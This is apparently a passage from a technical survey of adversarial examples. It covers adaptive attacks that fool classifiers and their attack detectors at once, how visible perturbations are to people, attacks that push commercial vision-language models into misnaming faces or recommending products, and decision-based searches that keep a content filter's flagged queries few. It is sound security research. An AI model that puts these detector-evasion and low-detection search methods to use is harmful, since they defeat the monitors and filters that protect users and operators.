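| Loans | Gradient descent, rules ignored | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Loans | The same, then a solver repairs the record | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | Penalty for broken rules added to the loss | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 |
| Loans | Genetic search with separate goals | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| Botnet | Gradient descent, rules ignored | 0 | 100 | 0 |
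| Botnet | The same, then a solver repairs the record | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Botnet | Penalty for broken rules added to the loss | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Botnet | Genetic search with separate goals | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the botnet data, plain gradient descent fools the classifier every time but never produces a valid record. Repairing the records afterwards undoes the attack. The added penalty cuts the fooling rate to 17.6% and still yields no valid records. The genetic search keeps a population of altered records and ranks them separately on error, size and rule-breaking, so it doesn't need a weight to trade one goal off against another. Testing with only the first three methods would have made the botnet classifier look secure.

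### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues keep gradient descent but drop the weighted sum. Their selective attack works on one condition at a time:

- if f(x_i) ≠ t, step along −∇L(x_i)
- if f(x_i) = t, step along −∇s(x_i)

The attack applies the size correction Π_r after every step. In the one-number example, u rises past 0.4, falls back slightly, and rises again. Every value just above 0.4 meets both conditions, so the attacker can stop at any of them.

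The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, and then each step on one condition undoes progress on the other. The orthogonal attack therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other condition. While the classifier still gives the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view, the step follows

∇L − [(∇L·∇s)/‖∇s‖²]·∇s

and once the classifier outputs t, the step follows the same expression with L and s exchanged. The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching components.

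In a two-pixel image, suppose that brightening the first pixel by one small unit lowers the loss by 3, brightening the second lowers it by 1, and each change raises the suspicion score by 1. An ordinary gradient step brightens the first pixel by three units and the second by one, which lowers the loss by 10 and raises the score by 4. The orthogonal step brightens the first pixel by one unit and darkens the second by one, which lowers the loss by 2 and leaves the score unchanged, as long as the step is small. If the gradients are exactly opposed, nothing remains after the subtraction and the attack stalls, as it would in the one-number example.

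Bryniarski and colleagues tried the method on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants decoy weaknesses in the classifier during training and flags inputs that activate them.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal activity.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's prediction with that of a twin that works on a transformed image.
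- The steganalysis detector looks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, as one would when searching for a hidden message.

They tested the first three on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, and the last on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave a specific wrong answer chosen at random beforehand and the detector did not flag the image. The table gives the better of the two methods for each detector, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

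| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | r = 0.01, α = 5% | r = 0.01, α = 50% | r = 0.031, α = 5% | r = 0.031, α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

The column for a 50% false alarm rate shows whether attacked images look more normal to the detector than ordinary ones, though no operator could use a rate that high. At that rate, τ is the median score of ordinary images, so a success rate above 50% means that attacked images score below the median more often than ordinary images do.

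Neither attack is always better. At r = 0.01 and α = 5%, the selective attack beat Dense Layer Analysis 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack only 37%. Against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector at α = 50%, the orthogonal attack succeeded 77% of the time and the selective attack 49%. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence than the rest because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector, replaced its final stage with a small neural network, and used the simpler of its two sets of image features. They warn against applying either attack blindly to future defences.

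### Claims and refutations since 2017

The gap between the original figures and the re-tests was already familiar by 2021. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. They used images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits.

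Some detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because their designers had tested them only on weak attacks. A network that monitored the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of a stronger attack's inputs, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between attacked and untouched MNIST digits that disappeared on CIFAR-10. The difference came from the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are nearly always exactly zero and which a typical attack makes slightly positive.

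To attack with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner often merged the classifier and the detector into one function. If Z₁ to Z_N are the classifier's raw scores for its N classes, and the detector's raw output Z_D is positive when it raises an alarm, they add one more class with the score

Z_{N+1} = (Z_D + 1)·max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

If the top score is positive, the merged function outputs the extra class exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An ordinary attack that makes the merged function output t therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The table shows how much further from the original an attacked image had to be, on average, when the attack took the detector into account. Distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

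| Detector | Data | Distance without detector | Distance with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra class for attacks | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Rarity of the image's inner features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

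The first two detectors caught about 98% of attacks not designed to evade them, but they stopped none of the attacks that were, and increased the distance those attacks needed by only 10 to 13%. People begin to notice the changes at distances near 3.8, so the last two detectors gave some protection on digits. But the feature-rarity detector was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of attacked images scored as more typical than the originals.

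The detector based on randomised copies came closest to withstanding attack. It switches off parts of the network at random, repeats the prediction, and raises an alarm if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a merged function like the one above, but it still caught 60% of the attacks because the function varied too widely in scale for gradient descent to work well. When they instead searched for one image that fooled many fixed copies at once, 98% of attacks succeeded, so the first attempt had made the detector look stronger than it was. The necessary distance on CIFAR-10 grew about fivefold to 1.1, but people still could not see the change.

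The attacker does not need the operator's own copy of the protected classifier. Carlini and Wagner trained two protected classifiers, each on a different half of the data, and images made to fool the first also fooled the second 98% of the time. An attacker who knows how the operator built the detector and can obtain similar data therefore needs few live queries, even if the detector's parameters are secret.

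Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, have broken other kinds of defence too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and adaptive attacks got round all seven. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) takes from that study the rule that a test must let the attacker know how the defence works and adapt to it.

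Many recent detectors are still not tested against an attacker who knows the detector. *GradID* (2025) claims to detect over 92% of attacks on CIFAR-10 but acknowledges that it focuses mainly on non-adaptive ones. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a trained detector for physics data lowers the share of successful attacks to between 5% and 8%, but those attacks were generated against other training runs. Neither figure gives an upper limit on the damage an attacker who knows the detector could do. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) found a more basic fault in a 2018 detector. Its designers had tested it only on attacked images, so they could not have noticed any false alarms.

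When researchers do run adaptive tests, the results vary. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if it causes an error without raising an alarm, and defines robust accuracy as the share of attacks that fail. At a false alarm rate of 5%, its main detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21 to 23% under a weighted-sum attack. Adding a second component raised that to about 93%. The study also tested three values of λ, an orthogonal attack and a gradient-free attack, which is more than most designers do, but the figures so far come only from the detector's own designers.

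*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences against patches, which are conspicuous patterns that cover part of a scene and make a system overlook objects. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed the defence SAC but hardly affected PAD. Defences that used random or complicated models also held up comparatively well, but they make adaptive attacks harder to train, so some of their apparent strength may come from weak test attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) gives the same warning about defences that an attack cannot optimise through.

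### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

Designers can also use adaptive attacks as training material. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, leave the classifier alone and train only the detector, whose adjustable parameters are φ. The aim is

min over φ of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of [L_f(x + δ) + L_φ(x + δ)]

Here L_f is large when the classifier errs, and L_φ is large when the detector mistakes an attacked image for a clean one. The inner maximum is the worst joint attack on each training image, and the orthogonal method approximates it. The detector then trains on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and the cycle repeats.

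Lapid and colleagues tested six network designs on three image datasets, with r = 16/255 (about 0.063) and α = 5%. Before this training, the detectors caught ordinary attacks almost perfectly, but the orthogonal attack succeeded 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two. Afterwards, no success rate exceeded 6%, and most were zero. The classifier's accuracy on clean images did not change, but the system still discards clean images that set off false alarms.

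The designers ran these tests themselves, using the training attack and the closely related selective attack. Attacks succeeded less often as r grew, while at smaller limits up to 17% of orthogonal attacks got past some detectors. This is odd because a larger r permits every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot become worse. The attacks that succeeded at smaller limits were also available at r = 16/255, but the search failed to find them. The near-zero success rates therefore understate how vulnerable at least some of these detectors are.

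### Robust detection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size r can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size r/2. This theorem offers a way to judge claims that a detector is robust without devising a new attack.

The idea comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose genuine road signs produce a reading of exactly 0 for "stop" or 10 for "give way". A detector that rejects every other value catches any change smaller than 10, while a classifier that picks the nearest genuine value tolerates only changes smaller than 5.

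For the general case, call a guarded classifier robust on a clean input x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance r of x. The new classifier receives an input x′ within r/2 of x and works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x′, output its label.
2. Otherwise, search within r/2 of x′ for any input z that the detector accepts, and output the label of z.

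The search always succeeds, because x lies within r/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any z it finds lies at most r/2 + r/2 = r from x. By assumption, every accepted input within that distance gets the correct label, so the new classifier classifies x′ correctly.

The converse also holds. A classifier robust to r/2 can be used to build a detector that rejects x′ whenever some input within r/2 of it would receive a different label. If this detector accepts an x′ within r of x, the point halfway between them is within r/2 of both. The classifier gives this midpoint the same label as x′, because the detector accepted x′, and that label is correct, because the classifier is robust around x. However, the detector also rejects clean inputs on which the classifier is not robust.

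Both constructions need an exhaustive search around each input, which is impractical for a neural network. They need no additional training data, however. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, so even a slow classifier of such quality would be a surprise. A claim about a detector at size r can then be compared with the best known classifiers at size r/2. Where designers report only error rates, Tramèr uses the bound

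robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (α + β + the classifier's error on clean inputs)

He applied this to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes of length 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Another was said to detect changes to MNIST digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could substitute a genuine image of another digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke many of them.

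The same arithmetic applies to the detectors of Lapid and colleagues. One of their CIFAR-10 systems has a classifier with 94.2% clean accuracy, and they report no successful attacks at r = 16/255 and α = 5%. If so, at least 89% of images are safe, which implies a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifiers in Tramèr's survey reached only 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. Either the training method also produced a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks in the evaluation were too weak. Weak attacks are the more likely explanation, given the odd behaviour at larger r.

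The theorem ties progress on robust detectors to progress on robust classifiers, with detectors allowed about twice the perturbation size, but it does not rule robust detectors out. Detectors with a mathematical guarantee fit this pattern closely. One guaranteed 37% robust accuracy at r = 8/255, against 39% for the best guaranteed classifier at 4/255. A detector may be much faster than the one the theorem would construct, and Tramèr leaves open whether unlimited computation could produce better classifiers than those known today.

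The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover. This measure does not obey the inequality, so the theorem does not apply to the patch defences above.

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if even one harmful change to it escapes detection. An attacker with a copy of the detector can find that change in private, but an attacker without one may set off many alarms before finding it. A detector with low robust accuracy can therefore still use up the second attacker's detectability budget.

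### Graphs and the degree test

In graph data, the detector may be a classical statistical test. A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers, and links between them, such as citations. A classifier may label each node partly by its neighbours, so an attacker can change a node's label by adding or removing a few links. A size limit on changes to an image roughly tracks what people would notice, but a limit on changes to a large graph does not, because nobody can judge by eye whether the graph looks normal.

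Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann proposed a substitute in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced an attack called Nettack. A node's degree is its number of links, and in many networks the share of nodes with degree d falls off roughly as a power law, d^(−γ). Nettack compares the degrees in the original graph, D₀, with those in the altered graph, D₁, by a likelihood-ratio test:

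Λ = 2[ℓ(D₀) + ℓ(D₁) − ℓ(D₀ and D₁ pooled)]

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under the power law that best fits that set. If one power law fits both sets equally well, Λ is close to zero. Nettack limits the number of changes and permits only those that keep Λ below about 0.004. For two independent samples from the same power law, Λ would exceed that threshold by chance 95% of the time.

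The test sets a detectability budget that grows with the square root of the graph's size. For n nodes and small changes, Λ is approximately nδ²/2, where δ is the relative change in the average logarithm of the degrees, measured from the smallest degree included. With γ = 2.5, an attacker can add about 14 links between nodes of degree 10 before Λ reaches 0.004 in a graph of 2,000 nodes, and about 140 in a graph of 200,000.

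The threshold is less strict than it seems from the 95% figure, because the two sets of degrees are not independent samples. Nearly every node has the same degree in both. The test also measures only degrees. If an attacker replaces the links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, all four nodes keep their degrees, so Λ stays at exactly zero no matter how many such exchanges the attacker makes. Each exchange may still connect papers from unrelated fields, which a check on the similarity of neighbours would flag.

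Later work made both criticisms. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who add new nodes. These attacks disturb the usual tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other, which a defender can exploit to remove the malicious links. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that attackers can easily adapt to tests based on simple rules while losing little of their effect, and that tests of whole-graph statistics such as the degree distribution may overlook an attack until the changes become severe. They propose a learned detector that scores every link separately and then combines the scores. This detector examines far more than the degree test does, but an attacker who obtains a copy can add its score to the search, as with any of the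 image detectors.

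## Changes that people must not notice

The detectors considered so far were programs or statistical tests, but often the only check is a person who looks at the picture or reads the message. Like other detectors, people have a miss rate β and a false alarm rate α. But an attacker can't calculate the gradient of a person's suspicion, and testing every draft on a panel of viewers would be slow. Most image attacks in the research literature therefore cap the size of the change, on the assumption that nobody will notice a change below the cap.

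### Norms as stand-ins for visibility

A colour image is a list of numbers, usually three per pixel (for red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. If δ_i is the change to the i-th number, the usual measures of size are:

- the largest change, max |δ_i|
- the summed change, Σ|δ_i|
- the Euclidean length, √(Σδ_i²)

Changing one value by 100 and changing a hundred values by 1 both give a summed change of 100. The largest change is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the Euclidean length is 100 in the first and 10 in the second. All three measures are p-norms, (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), where δ_i is the change to the i-th value and p is 1 for the sum, 2 for the Euclidean length and infinite for the largest change.

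Two changes can be the same size under all of these norms, yet one can be easier to see. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) altered 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either around the eyes or at random positions. Every value moved by the same amount a, so each p-norm was a·288^(1/p) in both versions. The median viewer noticed the change around the eyes at a = 37 and the scattered one only at a = 62. At a = 50, both versions have a largest change of 50, a summed change of 14,400 and a Euclidean length of about 849, but a typical viewer would notice only the change around the eyes.

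Participants in this experiment increased the change to an image step by step until they could just tell it from the original. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed the attention checks. On a photograph of a panda, the median summed change at that point was 8,928 for 96 scattered dots and over a million for a standard adversarial attack. No p-norm fitted the results, though p = 3 came closest. The participants could return to the original at any time, so a reviewer who has never seen it would probably miss more.

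Other studies agree that the usual norms are poor measures of visibility. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected human ratings of altered images and found that the norms did not correlate with them. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants largely agreed on which altered images looked closest to the original, but their ranking differed from a ranking by summed change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating an image slightly greatly changes many pixel values, though people can hardly see the difference.

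One possible replacement for the norms is a learned distance such as LPIPS, which compares how two images activate the inner layers of a neural network. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) asked people whether pairs of images were the same or different, and found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often people saw a difference. Sen and colleagues rejected a network-based distance along with the norms, but their test was stricter. It required all just-noticeable changes to an image to be equally far from the original, and a distance can fail that test even if it correlates strongly with visibility overall.

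A hard cap has a further weakness, which Klemenc and Trittenbach demonstrated on two classifiers trained to resist attacks. With the largest change capped at 2/255 of the full range, attacks succeeded on 16% of images for the first classifier and 20% for the second. At 8/255 the order reversed, with 48% for the first and 42% for the second. Klemenc and Trittenbach replace the cap with a curve Ψ(d), the probability that a change of size d goes unnoticed:

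probability of damage = (1/n)·Σ Ψ(d_i)

Here d_i is the smallest successful change found for image i, and images on which no attack succeeded count as zero. An operator fits the curve to human judgements once for each application and can then reuse it for every classifier. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no human judgements for their comparison, so they built a substitute curve from the classifiers' average vulnerability. With this curve, the two classifiers came out almost level, at 0.44 and 0.43. The method assumes that changes of a given size are equally noticeable on average whichever classifier the attacker is trying to fool. This assumption could fail. In the cat photograph, for example, one classifier might lead the attacker to alter the eyes and another the background.

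### Distributing a change across an image

A limit on the summed change lets an attacker concentrate everything on a few values, which may then stand out as bright specks. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much such attacks depend on this freedom by adding a cap c on each colour value:

Σ|δ_i| ≤ r and |δ_i| ≤ c for every i

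Shirian and colleagues ran three established attacks (APGD, SLIDE and FMN) on six combinations of data and ordinary classifier. With values rescaled from 0 to 1, they set the summed limit r to 4 for the small CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet photographs. In each of the 18 cases, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. These caps were all between 2/255 and 32/255, and the median attack kept 97% of its uncapped success rate. The table shows some of these cases, along with results for two classifiers trained on attacked images.

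| Data | Classifier | Attack | Cap c | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | FMN | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained against summed-change attacks | APGD | 32/255 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
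| ImageNet | XCiT-S12, trained against largest-change attacks | APGD | none sufficed | 20.8% | – |

An attacker who uses the full ImageNet limit of 20 on summed change must alter at least 1,275 values to keep each change within a cap of 4/255. Shirian and colleagues measured the spread of the changes as (Σ|δ_i|)²/Σδ_i², which equals k when k values change by the same amount. On ResNet-50, at equal summed change, the cap raised this number from 215 to 1,770 and lowered the largest change from 0.46 to 0.016. The spread-out changes also had lower distances on LPIPS, an automated estimate of perceived difference, with a median about 68% lower for APGD. The comparison did not include human viewers.

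In the ViT-B/16 row, the success rate is higher with the cap than without it. As with Lapid and colleagues' detectors, the search under the looser limit must have missed some successful changes. In a similar case on ResNet-50, running APGD five times instead of once cut the capped attack's lead from 4 points to 2.

An attacker has to keep the change within the cap throughout the search. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, FMN succeeded about 92% of the time when it searched within the cap, but only 3.8% when Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished change to fit. Clipping removes part of the change without making up for it elsewhere, much as repairing finished botnet records undid the attack on them. A defender who tests only clipped attacks would therefore overestimate how much the cap protects.

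The last row of the table is the main exception. XCiT-S12 had learned to withstand small changes everywhere, so APGD apparently needed large changes in a few places. A viewer might spot attacks on such a classifier more easily, though Shirian and colleagues did not test this.

*Don't Waste the Noise*, a companion paper by Shirian and Vadaei (2026), examines how an attacker should distribute a limited total change across an image. The average change per colour value may not exceed 4/255, and the change at each location is capped at around 12/255. For an ImageNet input of about 150,000 values, the average limit allows a summed change of about 2,360, more than a hundred times the limit of 20 above. The targets are ten classifiers trained to resist attack.

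The method first measures how strongly each location affects the score of the correct class, and rescales these importance values M_i to average 1. The attack then maximises its usual objective plus a reward proportional to

Σ(M_i − 1)·|δ_i|

The reward is positive at locations of above-average importance and negative elsewhere. Ordinary attacks put about 11% of their total change in the most important tenth of the image, while the guided attack put 19 to 30% there. Its success rate rose by between 2.5 and 17.7 percentage points over the best comparable attack:

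| Data | Classifier | Best unguided attack | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-S12 | 30.8% | 33.4% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 27.0% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet | Network by Peng and colleagues | 37.2% | 54.9% |

Part of the gain from using an importance map comes from distributing the change unevenly across the image. In tests on ImageNet, the attack succeeded 24.0% of the time without a map, 29.2% with the map's values shuffled at random, and 36.8% with the real map. A specialised summed-change attack was still stronger than the map-guided attack.

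The guided attack also distorted the image more, according to LPIPS and similar measures, although its summed change was no larger. Its map shows where the classifier is sensitive but doesn't account for where people look. An attacker who has to get past a human viewer would need to weigh the classifier's sensitivity against where people look.

### How visible a working attack is

Attackers who cannot inspect the target model usually have to make larger changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* attacked commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without access to their internals. Its method alters a picture until several public image-recognition models represent it much as they represent a different picture that the attacker chose, and relies on the commercial models making the same mistake.

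One test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to pass for each of the other nine. No colour value could change by more than a set limit, measured on the 0–255 scale. At a limit of 8, the models output the name the attacker wanted in 22% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36% for Llama 4 Maverick, 49% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 54% for Grok 4.2. They failed to name the real person in 84 to 96% of cases. The wanted name almost never appeared at a limit of 4, but appeared much more often at 16.

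The researchers judged that changes of at most 8 ranged from barely noticeable to fairly apparent. The limit an attacker needs also depends on the picture and the goal. A change of at most 4 to a picture of an expensive watch was enough to make most of the tested models recommend a cheaper rival, but pictures of medicine boxes needed a limit of 32 because the models could read the printed text.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested whether people could notice a similar attack. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 untouched images and labelled each one. They identified 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 and 27.4% at a limit of 8. They also mislabelled more of the untouched images at 8 than at 16, so even the lower figure probably includes some guesses.

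With these figures, a picture goes unnoticed 58% of the time at 16 and 72.6% of the time at 8. If visibility and success are unrelated, an attacker who wants the most pictures that both fool the model and go unnoticed should therefore choose 16 when its success rate is more than 1.25 times the rate at 8. Repeated attacks, however, are likely to be noticed even at 8. If viewers notice each picture independently with a probability of 27.4%, the chance that they notice at least one of ten is 96%.

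A second test in the same study compared four attacks, all at a limit of 16. Participants saw ten images from each and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks and are not detection rates. They still show that attacks with the same limit can differ widely in visibility.

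Results in other studies vary with the images and the question. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a method that alters face photographs so that image generators cannot learn a person's likeness. Viewers were right 60.8% of the time at a limit of 8 and did no better than chance at 4. By contrast, the survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed participants a change of 8 as its example of a highly altered image.

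Even a patch, which is normally conspicuous, can go unnoticed. *IAP* (2025) describes a method that chooses the patch's position and colours to make it less visible. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning saw each altered image beside the original. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch.

Some attacks have no size limit, so only people can judge whether they are visible. *SCOOTER* (2025) sets out a procedure for testing this. Participants see real and altered images in random order and rate how modified each one looks, instead of answering yes or no. Six control items identify inattentive participants. The matching original is often not shown, which is closer to a reviewer's position than a side-by-side comparison. Video gives viewers more clues because they can also see how one frame follows another. Franzmeyer and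 colleagues tested people on videos of manipulated control tasks.

### Altered text

An attacker can change a pixel too slightly for anyone to see, but a reader sees every replaced word in a text, so the change goes unnoticed only if none of the new words looks odd. Misspelled words are usually easy to spot, and a spelling checker can often correct them, so Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) studied nine attacks that replace whole words in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They showed 378 participants reviews of films and services, some altered to make a classifier mistake praise for criticism or the reverse.

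In one study, participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered and identified 52.4% of the replaced words. Most earlier studies had used fewer than ten people and reached more favourable conclusions about the attacks. Participants in this larger study knew that some texts were altered, so ordinary readers might suspect fewer.

An attack on text also fails if it changes the meaning for human readers. For example, someone who alters a threat to evade a classifier still needs readers to find it threatening. Participants put 28.1% of the altered reviews in a different category from the original label. They also disagreed with the label on 11.2% of untouched reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Readers assigned the original label to 87.5% of texts altered by the attack IGA, but to only 55.4% of those altered by BAE or CLARE, which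 is barely better than chance. If readers and the classifier both give an altered text the same new label, the classifier has arguably made no mistake.

### Whether attackers need to be invisible

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that many real attackers don't need imperceptible changes. A spammer, for example, can write a new message from scratch, because the recipient has no earlier version to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers as a security problem should describe at least one realistic attacker who would have to follow them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concedes that stickers and unusual inputs often achieve the same ends as invisible changes.

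Concealment matters when a person sees the same input as the model and trusts the model's answer. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine can also see the photograph, and visible tampering would give them a reason to doubt the answer. The attack must therefore fool the model and also look ordinary to the person. Because that person rarely has the original, the altered photograph only needs to pass as a normal one.

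How ordinary an altered image must look depends on who sees it and what happens if they object. An auditor may later inspect a product photograph that a seller altered to win recommendations, so the picture has to look routine. Someone spreading a false story can still succeed if attentive readers notice the alteration, provided enough others believe the story. Someone trying to get forbidden images past a filter wants viewers to recognise the content, so some visible noise matters little.

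The observer may also be a program. In one example, three commercial models were given a portrait and its altered copy side by side and judged them to show different people. When asked which image had been manipulated, all three chose the altered copy because of its visible noise.

The model's answer can also reveal the attack. When researchers altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes to resemble Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended them and praised their "Air Jordan styling". A user looking at the worn-out pair could tell from this answer that something was wrong, no matter how small the change to the pixels was.

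## Searching for an attack when every query can be flagged

A black-box attacker has to search on the live system. Suppose someone wants to alter a banned image until it passes a social network's filter, which returns only "blocked" or "accepted". With each attempt, the attacker learns a little more about where the boundary between the two results lies. The version that finally gets through may look harmless, but by then the operator has a log of all the failed attempts.

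Researchers call this a decision-based attack. It usually starts from a harmless image that the filter accepts. The attacker mixes this image with the banned one in different proportions to measure how far the boundary lies from the banned image in that direction. The attacker then tries other directions to find one where the boundary is closer, so that a smaller change gets the banned image past the filter.

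### Two prices for a query

The first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later ones cut that number by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is the wrong thing to minimise. An accepted upload costs the attacker almost nothing, while a blocked one can contribute to the loss of an account. They therefore give each query a base price c₀ and each flagged query an additional price c_F. For n queries, of which m are flagged,

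cost = n·c₀ + m·c_F

The classifier also serves as the detector here, since a query counts as flagged when the classifier puts it in the forbidden category.

Earlier attacks do badly by this measure. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of them on ImageNet photographs and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave it the label the attacker wanted to escape. Between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. HopSkipJump typically needed 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged. RayS, which limits the largest change to any colour value, needed only 328, but 244 of those were flagged.

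A search that uses as few queries as possible has about half of them flagged, because a yes-or-no answer is most informative when both answers are equally likely. Binary search, for example, tests the midpoint between the accepted image and the banned one, discards half the range and repeats. If the boundary is equally likely to lie at any of 1,024 positions in that range, the search finds it in 10 queries, of which 5 are flagged on average.

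The attacker could instead start from the accepted image and move one position at a time towards the banned one. This takes about 512 queries on average, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to move 32 positions at a time until a query is flagged, then search the last interval one position at a time, which takes about 33 queries, 2 of them flagged. With c₀ = 1, the average costs are:

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost if c_F = 1 | Cost if c_F = 100 | Cost if c_F = 1,000 |
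|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 | 15 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Two-stage | 33 | 2 | 35 | 233 | 2,033 |
| One position at a time | 512 | 1 | 513 | 612 | 1,512 |

Binary search has the lowest combined total of queries and flags when each flag counts as less than about 8 ordinary queries, and the one-by-one search has the lowest total when each flag counts as more than about 480.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt existing attacks around such searches and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for OPT, an old attack that needs more queries than its successors because it measures many distances in full. With the one-by-one search, each measurement triggers only one flag. OPT's flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686, fewer than the newer HopSkipJump's 953.

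The number of additional queries varies widely. The modified RayS made 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. For attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, the increase was 350 to 1,420 times. The paper sometimes describes these multiples as increases in all queries and sometimes as increases in unflagged ones. A two-stage version of RayS made 1.77 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones than the original. It saves queries by stopping a measurement as soon as the new direction is clearly better than the old one, often before any query is flagged.

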